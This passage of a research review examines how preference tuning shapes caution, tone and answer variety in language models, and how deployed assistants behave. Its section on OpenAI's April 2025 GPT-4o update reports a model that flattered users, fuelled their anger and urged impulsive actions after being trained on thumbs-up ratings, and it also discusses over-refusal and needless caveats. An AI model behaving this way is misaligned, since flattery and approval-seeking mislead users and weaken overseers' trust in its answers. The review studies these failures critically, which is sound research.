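For the shift from engineering to cooking, the gaps were close to zero with every method, which Karouzos and colleagues take as a sign that helpfulness transfers easily. But Llama won 61.4% of cooking comparisons before any tuning and 61.5% after supervised fine-tuning and DPO on engineering answers. Its score on engineering questions rose from 54.6% to 60.7%, and none of that gain came from DPO. So the small gap doesn't show that anything learned from engineering preferences helped with cooking.

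The safety score is the share of answers that an automatic moderation tool does not flag. The researchers conclude that refusing cybercrime requests does not transfer, because imitating answers to cybercrime prompts left the score on violence prompts at about 39–42%. These results also need careful reading, because several methods barely taught the models to handle cybercrime safely. For example, GRPO reached only 43.9% on cybercrime and 39.5% on violence when its reward model had learned from cybercrime data.

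Where training did work, the improvement carried over to other kinds of harm. KTO applied directly to the pretrained OLMo model raised its safety score from 35.9% to 74.5% on cybercrime and from 48.2% to 76.5% on violence. This is evidence that safe behaviour can transfer between kinds of harm, but it doesn't show that a balance between helpfulness and caution can transfer, because a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would presumably score close to 100%.

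### What training on the target domain adds

The largest improvements came from pseudo-labelling. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, answer prompts from the target domain, then created preference pairs by labelling its answers as preferred and the original human-written ones as rejected. Supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's answers raised the smaller Llama model's win rate on news from 36.1% to 83.4%, and DPO with these pairs reached 78.5%. Results were about as good with a tenth of the data.

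Part of this improvement could come from having a better teacher, whatever the domain. To test this, the researchers also had the larger model write summaries of Reddit posts. Training on those raised the win rate on news only to 44.2% with supervised fine-tuning and 62.9% with DPO, so most of the benefit came from using material from the right domain. The high win rates may also reflect similar preferences in the teacher and the judge, since both are language models. The researchers compared the judge with people only on the engineering and cooking questions, where it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other.

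Pseudo-labelling also made the summaries much more alike. Semantic diversity, measured as one minus the average similarity between 16 summaries of the same article, was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning on Reddit and 0.24 after DPO on Reddit. With pseudo-labels, it fell to 0.07–0.08 for the methods that use fixed answers, though PPO and GRPO kept it at 0.22 and 0.25. (A later section covers the variety of general-purpose models' answers.)

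The models also lost variety in tone. A model tuned by DPO on Reddit data summarised an article on food fads in a direct, opinionated voice and one on football in a factual voice. The model trained on pseudo-labels began both summaries with "The article discusses". Phrases from this template appeared in about 10% of its summaries, close to its teacher's rate, but in only 0.2% of summaries by people or by Reddit-trained models. The LLM judge gave its highest scores to the models that had lost this variety. A developer who relied on a similar judge might not notice that an assistant had begun to answer every personal question in the same tone.

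Another remedy, which needs no preference labels from the target domain, is to include examples from that domain in supervised fine-tuning. When Karouzos and colleagues mixed news summaries with Reddit ones at this stage and then ran DPO on Reddit preferences alone, Llama's win rate on news rose from 58.1% to 68.5% and OLMo's from 41.7% to 66.9%. The order of training also mattered. Fine-tuning on news and then Reddit gave a win rate of 56.4% on news, while the reverse order gave 35.2%.

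These results suggest that a model's manner on new prompts depends heavily on the example answers it imitated before preference tuning. Similarly, *Value Drifts* (2025), which tracks Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models of several sizes through training, reports that supervised fine-tuning generally establishes the values a model expresses and that later preference tuning rarely changes them. If the same applies to risk framing, the people who write the example answers about jobs have more influence than those who compare answers afterwards.

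Both the method and the pairs may explain why preference tuning changes a model's values so little. If the chosen and rejected answers in popular datasets express much the same values, training on them would have little effect on the model's values. *Value Drifts* also used artificial pairs in which the researchers controlled the values, and found that different algorithms led to different values even with identical data. So at least some algorithms can probably change a model's values when the chosen and rejected answers express clearly different ones.

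Preference tuning can also undo what a model learned by imitation. Supervised fine-tuning on pseudo-labelled safety data gave OLMo scores of 99.8% on cybercrime and 95.6% on violence. When Karouzos and colleagues then ran DPO with pseudo-labelled pairs, the scores fell to 74.5% and 63.1%. KTO and ORPO did not cause this drop.

### Training on pairs that barely differ

Developers often discard pairs whose answers received similar ratings because they think the label is probably noise. This could remove many of the pairs that differ only in tone, since a judge may give both answers high marks. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, looked at two popular datasets of answers rated by language models and found that the ratings differed by less than 1 point in about half the pairs.

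In one experiment, researchers split the UltraFeedback dataset into three groups by the size of the difference between the two answers in each pair, then ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. The smaller the difference, the worse the model did on AlpacaEval. One known problem with pairs that differ little is likelihood displacement, in which training lowers the probability of both answers, even though DPO is meant to favour the chosen one. If a cautious answer and an encouraging one share most of their sentences, training the model away from one can also make the other less likely.

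Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, runs DPO on pairs with clear differences and then uses supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers from the rest. With a cut-off of 0.5 points, 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs fell into the second group. They report that MixDPO beat DPO and several variants on three benchmarks that use LLM judges.

This is a sensible way to use a pair whose chosen answer is good, because the model learns to write that answer without also learning to avoid an equally good alternative. But the label still determines which framing the model imitates, and a small difference can mean that both answers were bad. The benchmarks measure overall quality, so they don't show whether the method teaches a model to choose a suitable tone.

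### Whether the model learns a balance or a habit

Few experiments directly test whether a learned balance of caution and helpfulness carries over to new kinds of prompt. The experiments above measure win rates, harmful content or ranking accuracy, but some offer indirect evidence that models pick up surface habits.

Early in training, Wang and colleagues' reward models ranked 82% of pairs correctly when people had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when people had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the second group then rose slowly as the models saw more data, with little loss on the first. The models had apparently learned first that people usually prefer longer answers, and later what distinguishes the exceptions. If caution works the same way, a model might learn from a few hundred pairs that people usually prefer answers with warnings, but could need many more to learn when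 they don't.

In the cooking test, style carried over to a place where it may not belong. Asked whether chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey add flavour, a model tuned on engineering answers generated an explanation of how they absorb fat and prevent smoke, burning and fires. The ordinary judge tended to mark such answers as helpful. When Karouzos and colleagues used a second judge, instructed to penalise answers in the wrong style for a cooking forum, the engineering-tuned model's win rate fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while that of a model trained on pseudo-labelled cooking answers rose from 75.5% to 79.0%.

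The drop is small and partly due to the second judge's instructions. Some cooks might also prefer an explanation based on heat and fat. Still, the result shows that a general judge can miss a difference in manner that a more specific one detects.

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split each DPO update into the part that raises the chosen answer's probability and the part that lowers the rejected one's. They then measured whether each part moved the model towards the answers it would give at the end of training. On prompts like those in training, most of this movement came from raising the probability of chosen answers. On related prompts from another dataset, lowering the probability of rejected answers moved the model away from its final answers at first, but towards them later in training.

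The rejected answers may partly determine how a model responds to prompts it has never seen. If every rejected answer about jobs is encouraging, training could push the model away from encouragement in general. However, the method measures only the direction of each update, not the quality of the final answers.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

To test whether a model has learned to balance caution against helpfulness, rather than a habit of being equally cautious everywhere, researchers need cases where the right amount of caution varies with the facts. People who disagree about how cautious an adviser should be may still agree that someone with six months of savings needs more warning than someone with five years' worth. Researchers can use that agreement as a standard even when neither person's question has a single correct answer.

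The training prompts could all concern work and vary two facts independently: how long the person's savings would last, and whether the employer would take the person back. Each prompt would have three answers, of low, moderate and high caution, because comparing only two levels may not show where the best level is. The answers should contain the same facts, have the same average length, and use varied wording so that no single phrase marks the cautious one.

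Researchers would then train several versions of the same model:

- One learns from pairs in which the winning level of caution depends on the person's situation, as judged by several people.
- One learns from the same pairs, relabelled so that the more cautious answer always wins.
- One receives random labels, which shows how much tuning changes the model by itself.
- One only imitates the winning answers from the first set, which shows whether the comparisons add anything.

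The test prompts would come from other areas, such as moving abroad, optional surgery and mountain walks. Each would have a high-stakes and a low-stakes version that differ in a single fact, such as whether the walker has a guide. Some plain questions with little risk, such as how to register a business name, would show whether caution spreads to places where nobody wants it. People who don't know which model wrote an answer would rate its caution from 1 to 5. The table shows how the ratings should change from those of the untuned model:

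| What the model learned | High-stakes version | Low-stakes version | Plain question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that carries over | No change | No change | No change |
| A habit of caution | More cautious | More cautious | More cautious |
| To match caution to the stakes | Same or more cautious | Same or less cautious | No change |

The main measure would be the difference in caution between the high-stakes and low-stakes versions. This difference should grow if the model has learned to respond to the stakes, and stay roughly the same if it has learned a habit of caution that raises both ratings. With 200 matched pairs of prompts and independent ratings with a standard deviation of 1, the average difference would have a standard error of about 0.1 points, so an increase of half a point would be easy to detect. Because a model might respond to alarming words rather than to the facts, some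 prompts should use misleading wording, such as "only five years of savings" and "a full six months".

Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with several base models and tuning methods, given how differently Llama and OLMo responded to the same Reddit data. They should also have people choose between whole answers on the test prompts, since an answer can contain the right amount of caution and still be unhelpful.

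## Measurements of how varied trained models' answers are

A model that has learned to prefer one acceptable answer may stop giving the others, so that it gives the same kind of answer however often someone repeats the prompt. Researchers call this mode collapse. In theory, a small β is enough to cause it, but researchers have to measure trained models to find out how much variety remains in practice.

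### How Infinity-Chat sorted its prompts

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, built a dataset called Infinity-Chat from WildChat, a collection of the public's conversations with chatbots. They kept the 37,426 English messages to GPT-4 that were 15 to 200 characters long and not flagged in WildChat as toxic or harmful. They then used GPT-4o to classify each message by whether it sought meaningful information and whether it had one right answer or several valid ones. This produced 26,070 open-ended messages and 8,817 closed ones.

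About three-quarters of the sorted prompts were therefore open-ended, but the sample doesn't represent how people use assistants overall, because the length limit excludes pasted documents, long programs and detailed accounts of personal problems. "Open-ended" also covers much more than choices of tone or framing. About 58% of these prompts asked for creative writing and 24% for an explanation of a concept (a prompt could fall into several categories). A concept can have many good explanations that all say the same thing.

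To check the sorting, 86 people looked at 100 of the open-ended prompts, three people to a prompt. For 89% of the prompts, a majority agreed that the prompt was open-ended. They judged that a prompt had more than 20 reasonable answers in 35% of judgements and fewer than three in 19%. They saw no closed prompts, so the check doesn't measure how many open-ended ones GPT-4o missed.

### How similar the answers were

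Jiang and colleagues had more than 70 models answer each of 100 prompts 50 times, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They used another model to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each model and prompt, they then averaged the similarity between the embeddings over all pairs of answers. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers drawn at random from the whole collection had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2.

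The contrast makes 0.8 look more alarming than it is, because two random answers usually concern different subjects, whereas any two answers to the job question would mention savings and a business. Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. A better baseline would be 50 people's answers to the same prompt. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly defines mode collapse as answers that are more alike than those of the target the model should match, and reports that some models are too varied on some datasets.

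When the 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their 1,250 answers formed two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to describe a range of iPhone cases, including "with bold, eye-catching". For a typical prompt, the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models.

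Making word choice more random helped only partly. With min-p sampling and a much higher temperature (the setting that controls randomness), similarity still exceeded 0.8 in 61% of cases. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

The embedding is the main weakness when measuring risk framing. Like other measures based mainly on content, it could rate the cautious and encouraging answers to the job question as near-duplicates, so a high score doesn't show that a model always frames a risk in the same way.

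### Model scores where people disagree

Infinity-Chat also includes 31,250 human judgements. For 50 of the prompts, Jiang and colleagues sorted the models' answers to each one into 15 clusters and took one answer from each cluster to get a varied selection. Twenty-five people rated each of the 750 answers from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. For the other 12,500 judgements, people compared 10 pairs of answers per prompt, with 25 people for each pair.

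The researchers compared each answer's average rating with three kinds of automatic score: how probable language models found the text, what reward models gave it, and how LLM judges rated it. They then repeated the comparison on the answers that people disagreed about most. The table gives the correlations, using three of the six measures of disagreement they tried:

| Answers included | Language-model probability | Reward models | LLM judges |
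|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.361 | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| 90 most contested, by how evenly the ratings spread (entropy) | 0.045 | 0.228 | 0.254 |
| 90 most contested, by share of people outside the most common rating | 0.177 | 0.377 | 0.277 |
| 90 most contested, by agreement corrected for chance | 0.317 | 0.272 | 0.316 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that language-model probabilities, reward-model scores and LLM-judge scores all match people's judgments less well where people disagree, whichever measure is used. Their results support this for language-model probabilities, though the drop is small on one measure. But reward models did slightly better on contested answers under one measure, and so did LLM judges under another. With 90 answers, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so the changes for reward models and judges could easily be due to chance.

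Some drop is also likely even if a score works equally well everywhere. When ratings spread across the whole scale, their average tends to be near 3, so contested answers differ less in average rating and there is less variation for any score to predict.

The same problem affects a second test, on answers of similar quality. The correlation for reward models fell to 0.096 when the researchers selected the most similar 40% of answers from all prompts together, but was 0.300 when they selected within each prompt. This is probably because selecting within each prompt left the differences between prompts in place.

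Jiang and colleagues worry that reward models give very different scores to answers that people rate equally highly. Correlations can't show this, because they don't measure the size of the gaps between scores. However, a developer could use the 25 ratings per answer to estimate how many answers to a prompt are widely acceptable, by counting how many people rated each answer 4 or 5.

### Alternatives that annotators never see

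Mode collapse can also affect later training, since annotators can't choose a kind of answer that the models never write. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied how often this happens with differences in values.

The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people for the researchers, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and picked a favourite from four answers to each. The researchers had prepared three of the answers to represent the two ends and the middle of a value dimension, and the fourth was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

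The analysis concentrates on two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the second from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise personal autonomy. For a prompt about ideas for redecorating a living room, the survival answer recommended practical, durable things and the self-expression answer stressed personal style. The contrast in the second dimension is similar to the one in the job question, where the cautious answer appeals to security and the encouraging one to independence.

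People's average choices clustered around the middle, but every country had many people towards each end. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the balanced one. In English, all the models leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and only 41% of participants' scores fell in the region the models covered. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

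The survey probably exaggerates how much people differ. If the prompts divided evenly between the two dimensions, each person made only about seven choices per dimension. With so few choices, scores on the 0 to 1 scale would have had a standard deviation of about 0.15 even if everyone had picked at random among the three prepared answers. The 41% may also be too low, because the main analysis left out every case in which a person liked Llama's default answer best.

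The finding about missing alternatives doesn't depend on these numbers. Developers typically show annotators at most four answers, and in 60–80% of cases a set of four included none that expressed traditional values. The same was true of survival values. As with the missing levels of caution discussed earlier, collecting more such sets would not fill the gap.

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" in a single reply. This raised coverage of all four kinds of value, although they did not name any of them in the instruction.

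They also tested whether the method helps a model learn. Using prompts from the PRISM dataset, they had a GPT-4o judge choose whichever answer better expressed a particular value, then tuned models on those choices. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B expressed the value more strongly after supervised fine-tuning and DPO than before, with 50% meaning no change:

| Value to learn | Ordinary samples, one model | Ordinary samples, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
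|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Ordinary answers from 21 models moved Llama some way towards survival values, so Zhang and colleagues go too far when they say that standard methods cannot learn these preferences from ordinary samples. But contrasting answers from one model worked far better than ordinary answers from 21. The advantage appeared with almost every tuning method. One exception was steering Llama-3.1-8B towards survival values with examples in the prompt, which gave 42.8% with the contrasting answers and 49.4% with the 21 models' answers.

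The same judge supplied the labels and graded the results, and it applied a single value to every pair, which real annotators would not do. The experiment is therefore good evidence that contrasting answers make a preference easier to learn, but weaker evidence that people who hold those values would like the tuned model, especially if a model asked to represent a value writes a caricature of it.

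The researchers then used the method with real annotators to create the Community Alignment dataset, which has 192,137 comparisons by 3,196 people in the same five countries. About 63% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, people chose among three contrasting answers and one default answer. At least ten people judged each of 2,559 comparisons, and the median annotator made 67 comparisons. Because many choices come from the same person and many people judged the same prompts, the dataset can be used to look for lasting differences between annotators. In 28% of conversations, annotators also explained their choices.

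### What reduces the variety

Infinity-Chat's similarity figures and the Community Alignment survey both come from finished models, so they can't show which stage of training made the answers alike. Finding that out requires measuring how varied the same model's answers are before and after each stage.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did this with Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies from every stage. The "Think" version learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models. The "Instruct" version started from the fine-tuned Think model and then imitated answers from a wider range of sources. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. A third group, RL-Zero, had only reinforcement learning. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured variety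 by the average distance between their embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety:

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In both full versions, supervised fine-tuning removed more variety than DPO. DPO probably did little to Think because so little variety was left to remove. The Instruct version regained a median of 40% of what Think's fine-tuning had lost, which suggests that narrow examples reduce variety and broader ones can partly restore it. However, these results come from one model family, and fine-tuning came before DPO, so it could remove variety first.

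The study also confirms the doubt about embeddings. On PRISM prompts, which include contested topics, Think lost 78% of its variety as measured by embeddings, but an automatic test for conflicting statements found more contradiction than agreement among its answers. The answers had come to sound alike while still making opposing claims. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of views or incoherence.

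Other before-and-after studies attribute more of the loss of variety to preference tuning. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* found less variety after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning, and the summarising experiments under domain shift found the same for DPO. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After alignment, for 40–79% of questions in the TruthfulQA test, all the answers to a question meant the same thing. The test covers common misconceptions, however, so repeating the same true answer is often desirable. The results can all be right if the loss at each stage depends on the data, as Olmo's two versions suggest.

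One explanation for the loss of variety in preference tuning is typicality bias, annotators' tendency to prefer familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), by Jiayi Zhang and co-workers, for the evidence. They found that annotators tend to favour answers to which pretrained models assign higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats mode collapse as partly a data problem that a different algorithm would not remove.

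The formula for the ideal tuned model shows how a small bias can grow. Suppose two answers are equally good, but familiarity adds α × log ref(y) to an answer's reward, where ref(y) is its probability under the reference model. The ideal model's probabilities are then proportional to

ref(y)^(1 + α/β)

If the reference model gives the familiar answer 60% of the time and α is 0.1, the tuned model gives it 69% of the time at β = 0.1 and 92% at β = 0.02. A more accurate reward model would reproduce the annotators' bias more closely, so it would not help.

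Typicality bias can't directly explain what happened to Olmo during supervised fine-tuning, which uses no preference labels. It could have had an indirect effect, since some of Instruct's examples came from GPT-4, which had already been through preference tuning.

Shared training data may explain why different companies' models resemble one another. Jiang and colleagues suggest common data suppliers or training on other models' output, but the companies don't disclose enough to test this. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Hamilton and Mimno linked an open model's recurring stories about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Typicality bias could also make models converge, because models that learned from similar web text would assign high probability to the same answers.

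Models can often still give the missing answers when asked. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models chose the same option in more than 94% of calls on prompts where every option should have been equally likely, even though they could describe the right probabilities. The *Verbalized Sampling* method uses this ability by asking for several answers with a probability for each. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this method did no better than asking for all the answers at once. But a person asking the job question may not realise there is another framing to ask for.

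### Whether one good answer is enough

A defender of current training can say that a person who asks a question once needs only one good answer. The Olmo results partly support this. On creative writing, the variety among 16 stories fell from the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories to about 2.6, but an LLM judge preferred the fully trained models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. Some of the lost variety also consisted of mistakes. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a coding test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

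Similar answers are unhelpful when a person wants several ideas. About 15% of Infinity-Chat's open-ended prompts were requests for brainstorming. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives mathematical proofs as another case, since trying again is useful only if the new attempt uses a different approach.

It is also incomplete for advice, because different people need different answers, even if each person may need only one. If most assistants favour self-expression over security, someone better served by the cautious answer can't easily find it by switching to a competitor, and random variation wouldn't help them either.

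Variety would help if it followed the person's circumstances, but the similarity measurements provide little evidence about whether it does, because they repeat the same prompt. A model could give nearly identical answers every time someone with six months of savings asks about quitting their job, and still give a suitably different answer to someone with five years of savings. To measure this, researchers would have to compare how much a model's answers change between people with how much they change when the same person asks again.

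## Observations of deployed assistants

Millions of people use released assistants for real decisions, so observing these assistants can reveal problems that experiments miss. But companies usually change several parts of an assistant at once and publish few details, so it is much easier to see how an assistant behaves than to find out why.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. If someone had asked it whether to leave their job, it might have told them to quit the same day.

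The update included fresher data, changes to memory, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Unlike preference pairs, these ratings apply to one answer at a time. They come from the person who asked the question rather than a hired annotator.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and their weights affect how the models behave. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, although each change had looked beneficial on its own.

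Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer by 0.4 points. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal tuned model gives the frank answer 99.8% of the time after one change, 88% after two, and 12% after all three. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

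The tests before release mostly looked good. OpenAI found no serious problem in its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Thumbs ratings had just become part of the training reward, so a model trained to earn good ratings would probably do well in the trial whether or not its advice had improved.

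Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

After two days of monitoring usage, internal signals and user feedback, the company concluded on Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions placed before each conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

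### Whether approval can set tone

OpenAI may simply have given one signal too much weight. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to an excessive focus on short-term feedback and says OpenAI will give long-term satisfaction more weight. The second account says only that each change may have contributed. OpenAI has not published results for a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

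The trial partly supports the more sweeping conclusion that aggregate approval can't set an assistant's tone at all, because users' approval favoured release while the people who had doubts were experts who knew the company's written standards. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that those standards, set out in the Model Spec, already prohibited sycophancy.

But user feedback also helped reveal the problem within two days. OpenAI does not explain what its primary reward signal measures. If that signal came from a reward model trained on people's comparisons, one kind of human approval had been limiting the effect of another.

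The episode better supports the narrower claim that approval ratings cannot determine how much weight they should receive. OpenAI had to decide that weight by some other standard. It has since promised to let concerns about personality block a release even when user trials look good.

The episode also involved clear faults. Urging someone to act on impulse is not an acceptable answer to the job question, so the failure is little evidence of whether user ratings could be a good way to choose between the cautious and encouraging answers.

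### Letting users choose the tone

In its first account, OpenAI also conceded that one default could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and promised a choice of personalities. By September 2026, it offered a default personality and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains that users can also ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* dates these controls to December 2025.

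OpenAI says that a personality changes how ChatGPT communicates, not what it can do or which safety rules it follows. Its sample replies show that the content can change too. In one example, someone has read a user's message but not replied for an hour, and the user asks whether they are overthinking it. The Professional reply is that they probably are, while the Efficient reply is that the user can't conclude anything without more data.

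The personalities may affect how answers present risk, although none of the controls is labelled "caution". OpenAI says that Candid clearly points out risks and gaps, and that Friendly brings out trade-offs and likely outcomes. A Candid answer to the job question might therefore mention the limited savings earlier.

Businesses that build on these models can also set the tone. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality* advises them to describe the personality they want in their instructions to the model. Similarly, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Anthropic's model Claude to respect these businesses' right to make reasonable product decisions without justifying them, which presumably includes decisions about tone.

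A company that offers a choice of tones concedes that no single tone is right for everyone. This is close to steerable pluralism, with the user specifying the style. Users who never open the settings get the default, which OpenAI keeps changing. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, updates in 2026 made ChatGPT's standard models more conversational in January, more measured in February, and more natural in everyday conversation in May. A March update reduced unnecessary caveats in response to user feedback. This lowered one kind of caution for everyone using the updated model, and OpenAI offers no separate control for caution.

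### How far users can change caution

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) gives each rule a level of authority, which determines who can override it. Personalisation in ChatGPT may override only the lowest level, called "guideline". Users can override guidelines implicitly. For example, asking for a realistic pirate voice overrides the guideline against swearing.

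OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) puts tone and style at this level. A blog commentary, thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, covers the levels of other rules in the February 2025 edition, some of which concern caution:

| Rule | Level | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Use a suitable tone and style | Guideline | Users and developers, even by implication |
| Express uncertainty | Guideline | Users and developers, even by implication |
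| Avoid sycophancy | User | Users and developers, by explicit instruction |
| Avoid giving regulated advice, such as financial advice | Developer | Developers, by explicit instruction |
| Avoid contributing to catastrophic or direct physical harm | Root | Neither users nor developers |

Caution is often harder to change than tone, though a user can ask for less hedging as easily as for a chattier style. Warmth also has fixed limits. In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section to its Model Spec that discourages language likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, and no personality setting can override it.

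Risk framing in the job question seems closest to a question of tone, since both answers are accurate. A user could presumably get the encouraging answer by asking for it. But if a judge regards advice about living on savings as financial advice, the rule on regulated advice may apply, which the user could not remove.

Anthropic relies less on fixed rules. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues prefer to cultivate judgement, and they treat excessive caution as a real drawback. They warn that a rule to recommend professional help whenever emotional topics come up, even when this doesn't serve the person, could teach Claude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. The proposed experiment on caution could test this kind of prediction about generalisation, but the constitution gives no experimental evidence for this one.

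Under the constitution, Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and consider their long-term wellbeing. In the job question, respecting that right supports helping the person carry out their plan, and considering their wellbeing supports mentioning the savings. Neither determines which should come first. Askell and colleagues accept that relying on judgement makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate, and that the constitution may be unclear or even contradictory in places.

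### Twelve models and conflicting values

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, tested how models behave when legitimate values conflict. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that earlier research had identified in Claude's conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a user question that forced a trade-off, then two more versions, one leaning towards each value. After removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 prompts, of which about 300,000 were clearly distinct.

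Some of these prompts resemble the job question. In one, a parent of two small children asks whether to co-found a startup that would mean working 70 to 80 hours a week and could easily fail.

Twelve models answered the prompts: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each prompt, Claude 4 Opus described seven approaches to each value, from strongly opposing it (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and the researchers used a model to score each answer against these descriptions. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores on whichever value divided the models more. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, the standard deviation when six models score 1 and six score 4.

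Most of the models diverged widely on more than 70,000 prompts, which shows that similar-looking assistants can handle the same trade-off very differently. The researchers designed the prompts to create conflict, so models may not disagree this often in ordinary use.

The values that models expressed also tended to vary by company. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini emotional depth. Personal growth and wellbeing, which matters for the job question, showed no clear division by company. In one prompt, a 30-year-old with $20,000 asked for exact investment orders and no explanations. Gemini, Grok and OpenAI's o4-mini gave the orders, but most of the other models did not.

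These patterns depend partly on how the values were measured. The list of values came from conversations with Claude, and Claude 4 Opus identified the values in each model's responses, including its own. It may detect distinctions relevant to Claude's values more readily than other distinctions.

### What written rules leave open

Zhang and colleagues then checked the five OpenAI models against the edition of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) had published that April. Three models from different companies read the whole document and judged each answer. The table uses their majority verdicts on 1,000 prompts of each kind, and "flagged" means that they found an answer non-compliant or ambiguous:

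| Verdict on the five answers | Random prompts | Prompts that divided all 12 models | Prompts that divided OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compliant | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one flagged | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All flagged | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The researchers conclude that disagreement between models strongly predicts problems in the written rules. Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation, which is that the more the answers differ, the more likely it is that at least one breaks a rule, even if the rules are clear. The last row is better evidence, since a prompt on which every answer fails may expose a contradiction in the rules. But every answer failed on only about one in twenty of the prompts that divided OpenAI's models, and difficult prompts could cause both disagreement and mistakes.

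The first row matters more for questions with several acceptable answers. On 17.9% of the prompts that sharply divided OpenAI's models, the judges found all five answers compliant. In one case, a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence. Every model refused to explain how to make a gun and was judged compliant, though only some suggested other ways to stay safe.

Zhang and colleagues regard this as a lack of detail in the rules, and the fuller answers do seem better here. For other prompts, perhaps the rules should allow very different answers. The cautious and encouraging answers to the job question could both pass, and a rule against either would be odd. Rules can define a range of acceptable answers, but something else has to determine which one the model gives. That could be preference tuning, the examples it imitated, or the system prompt.

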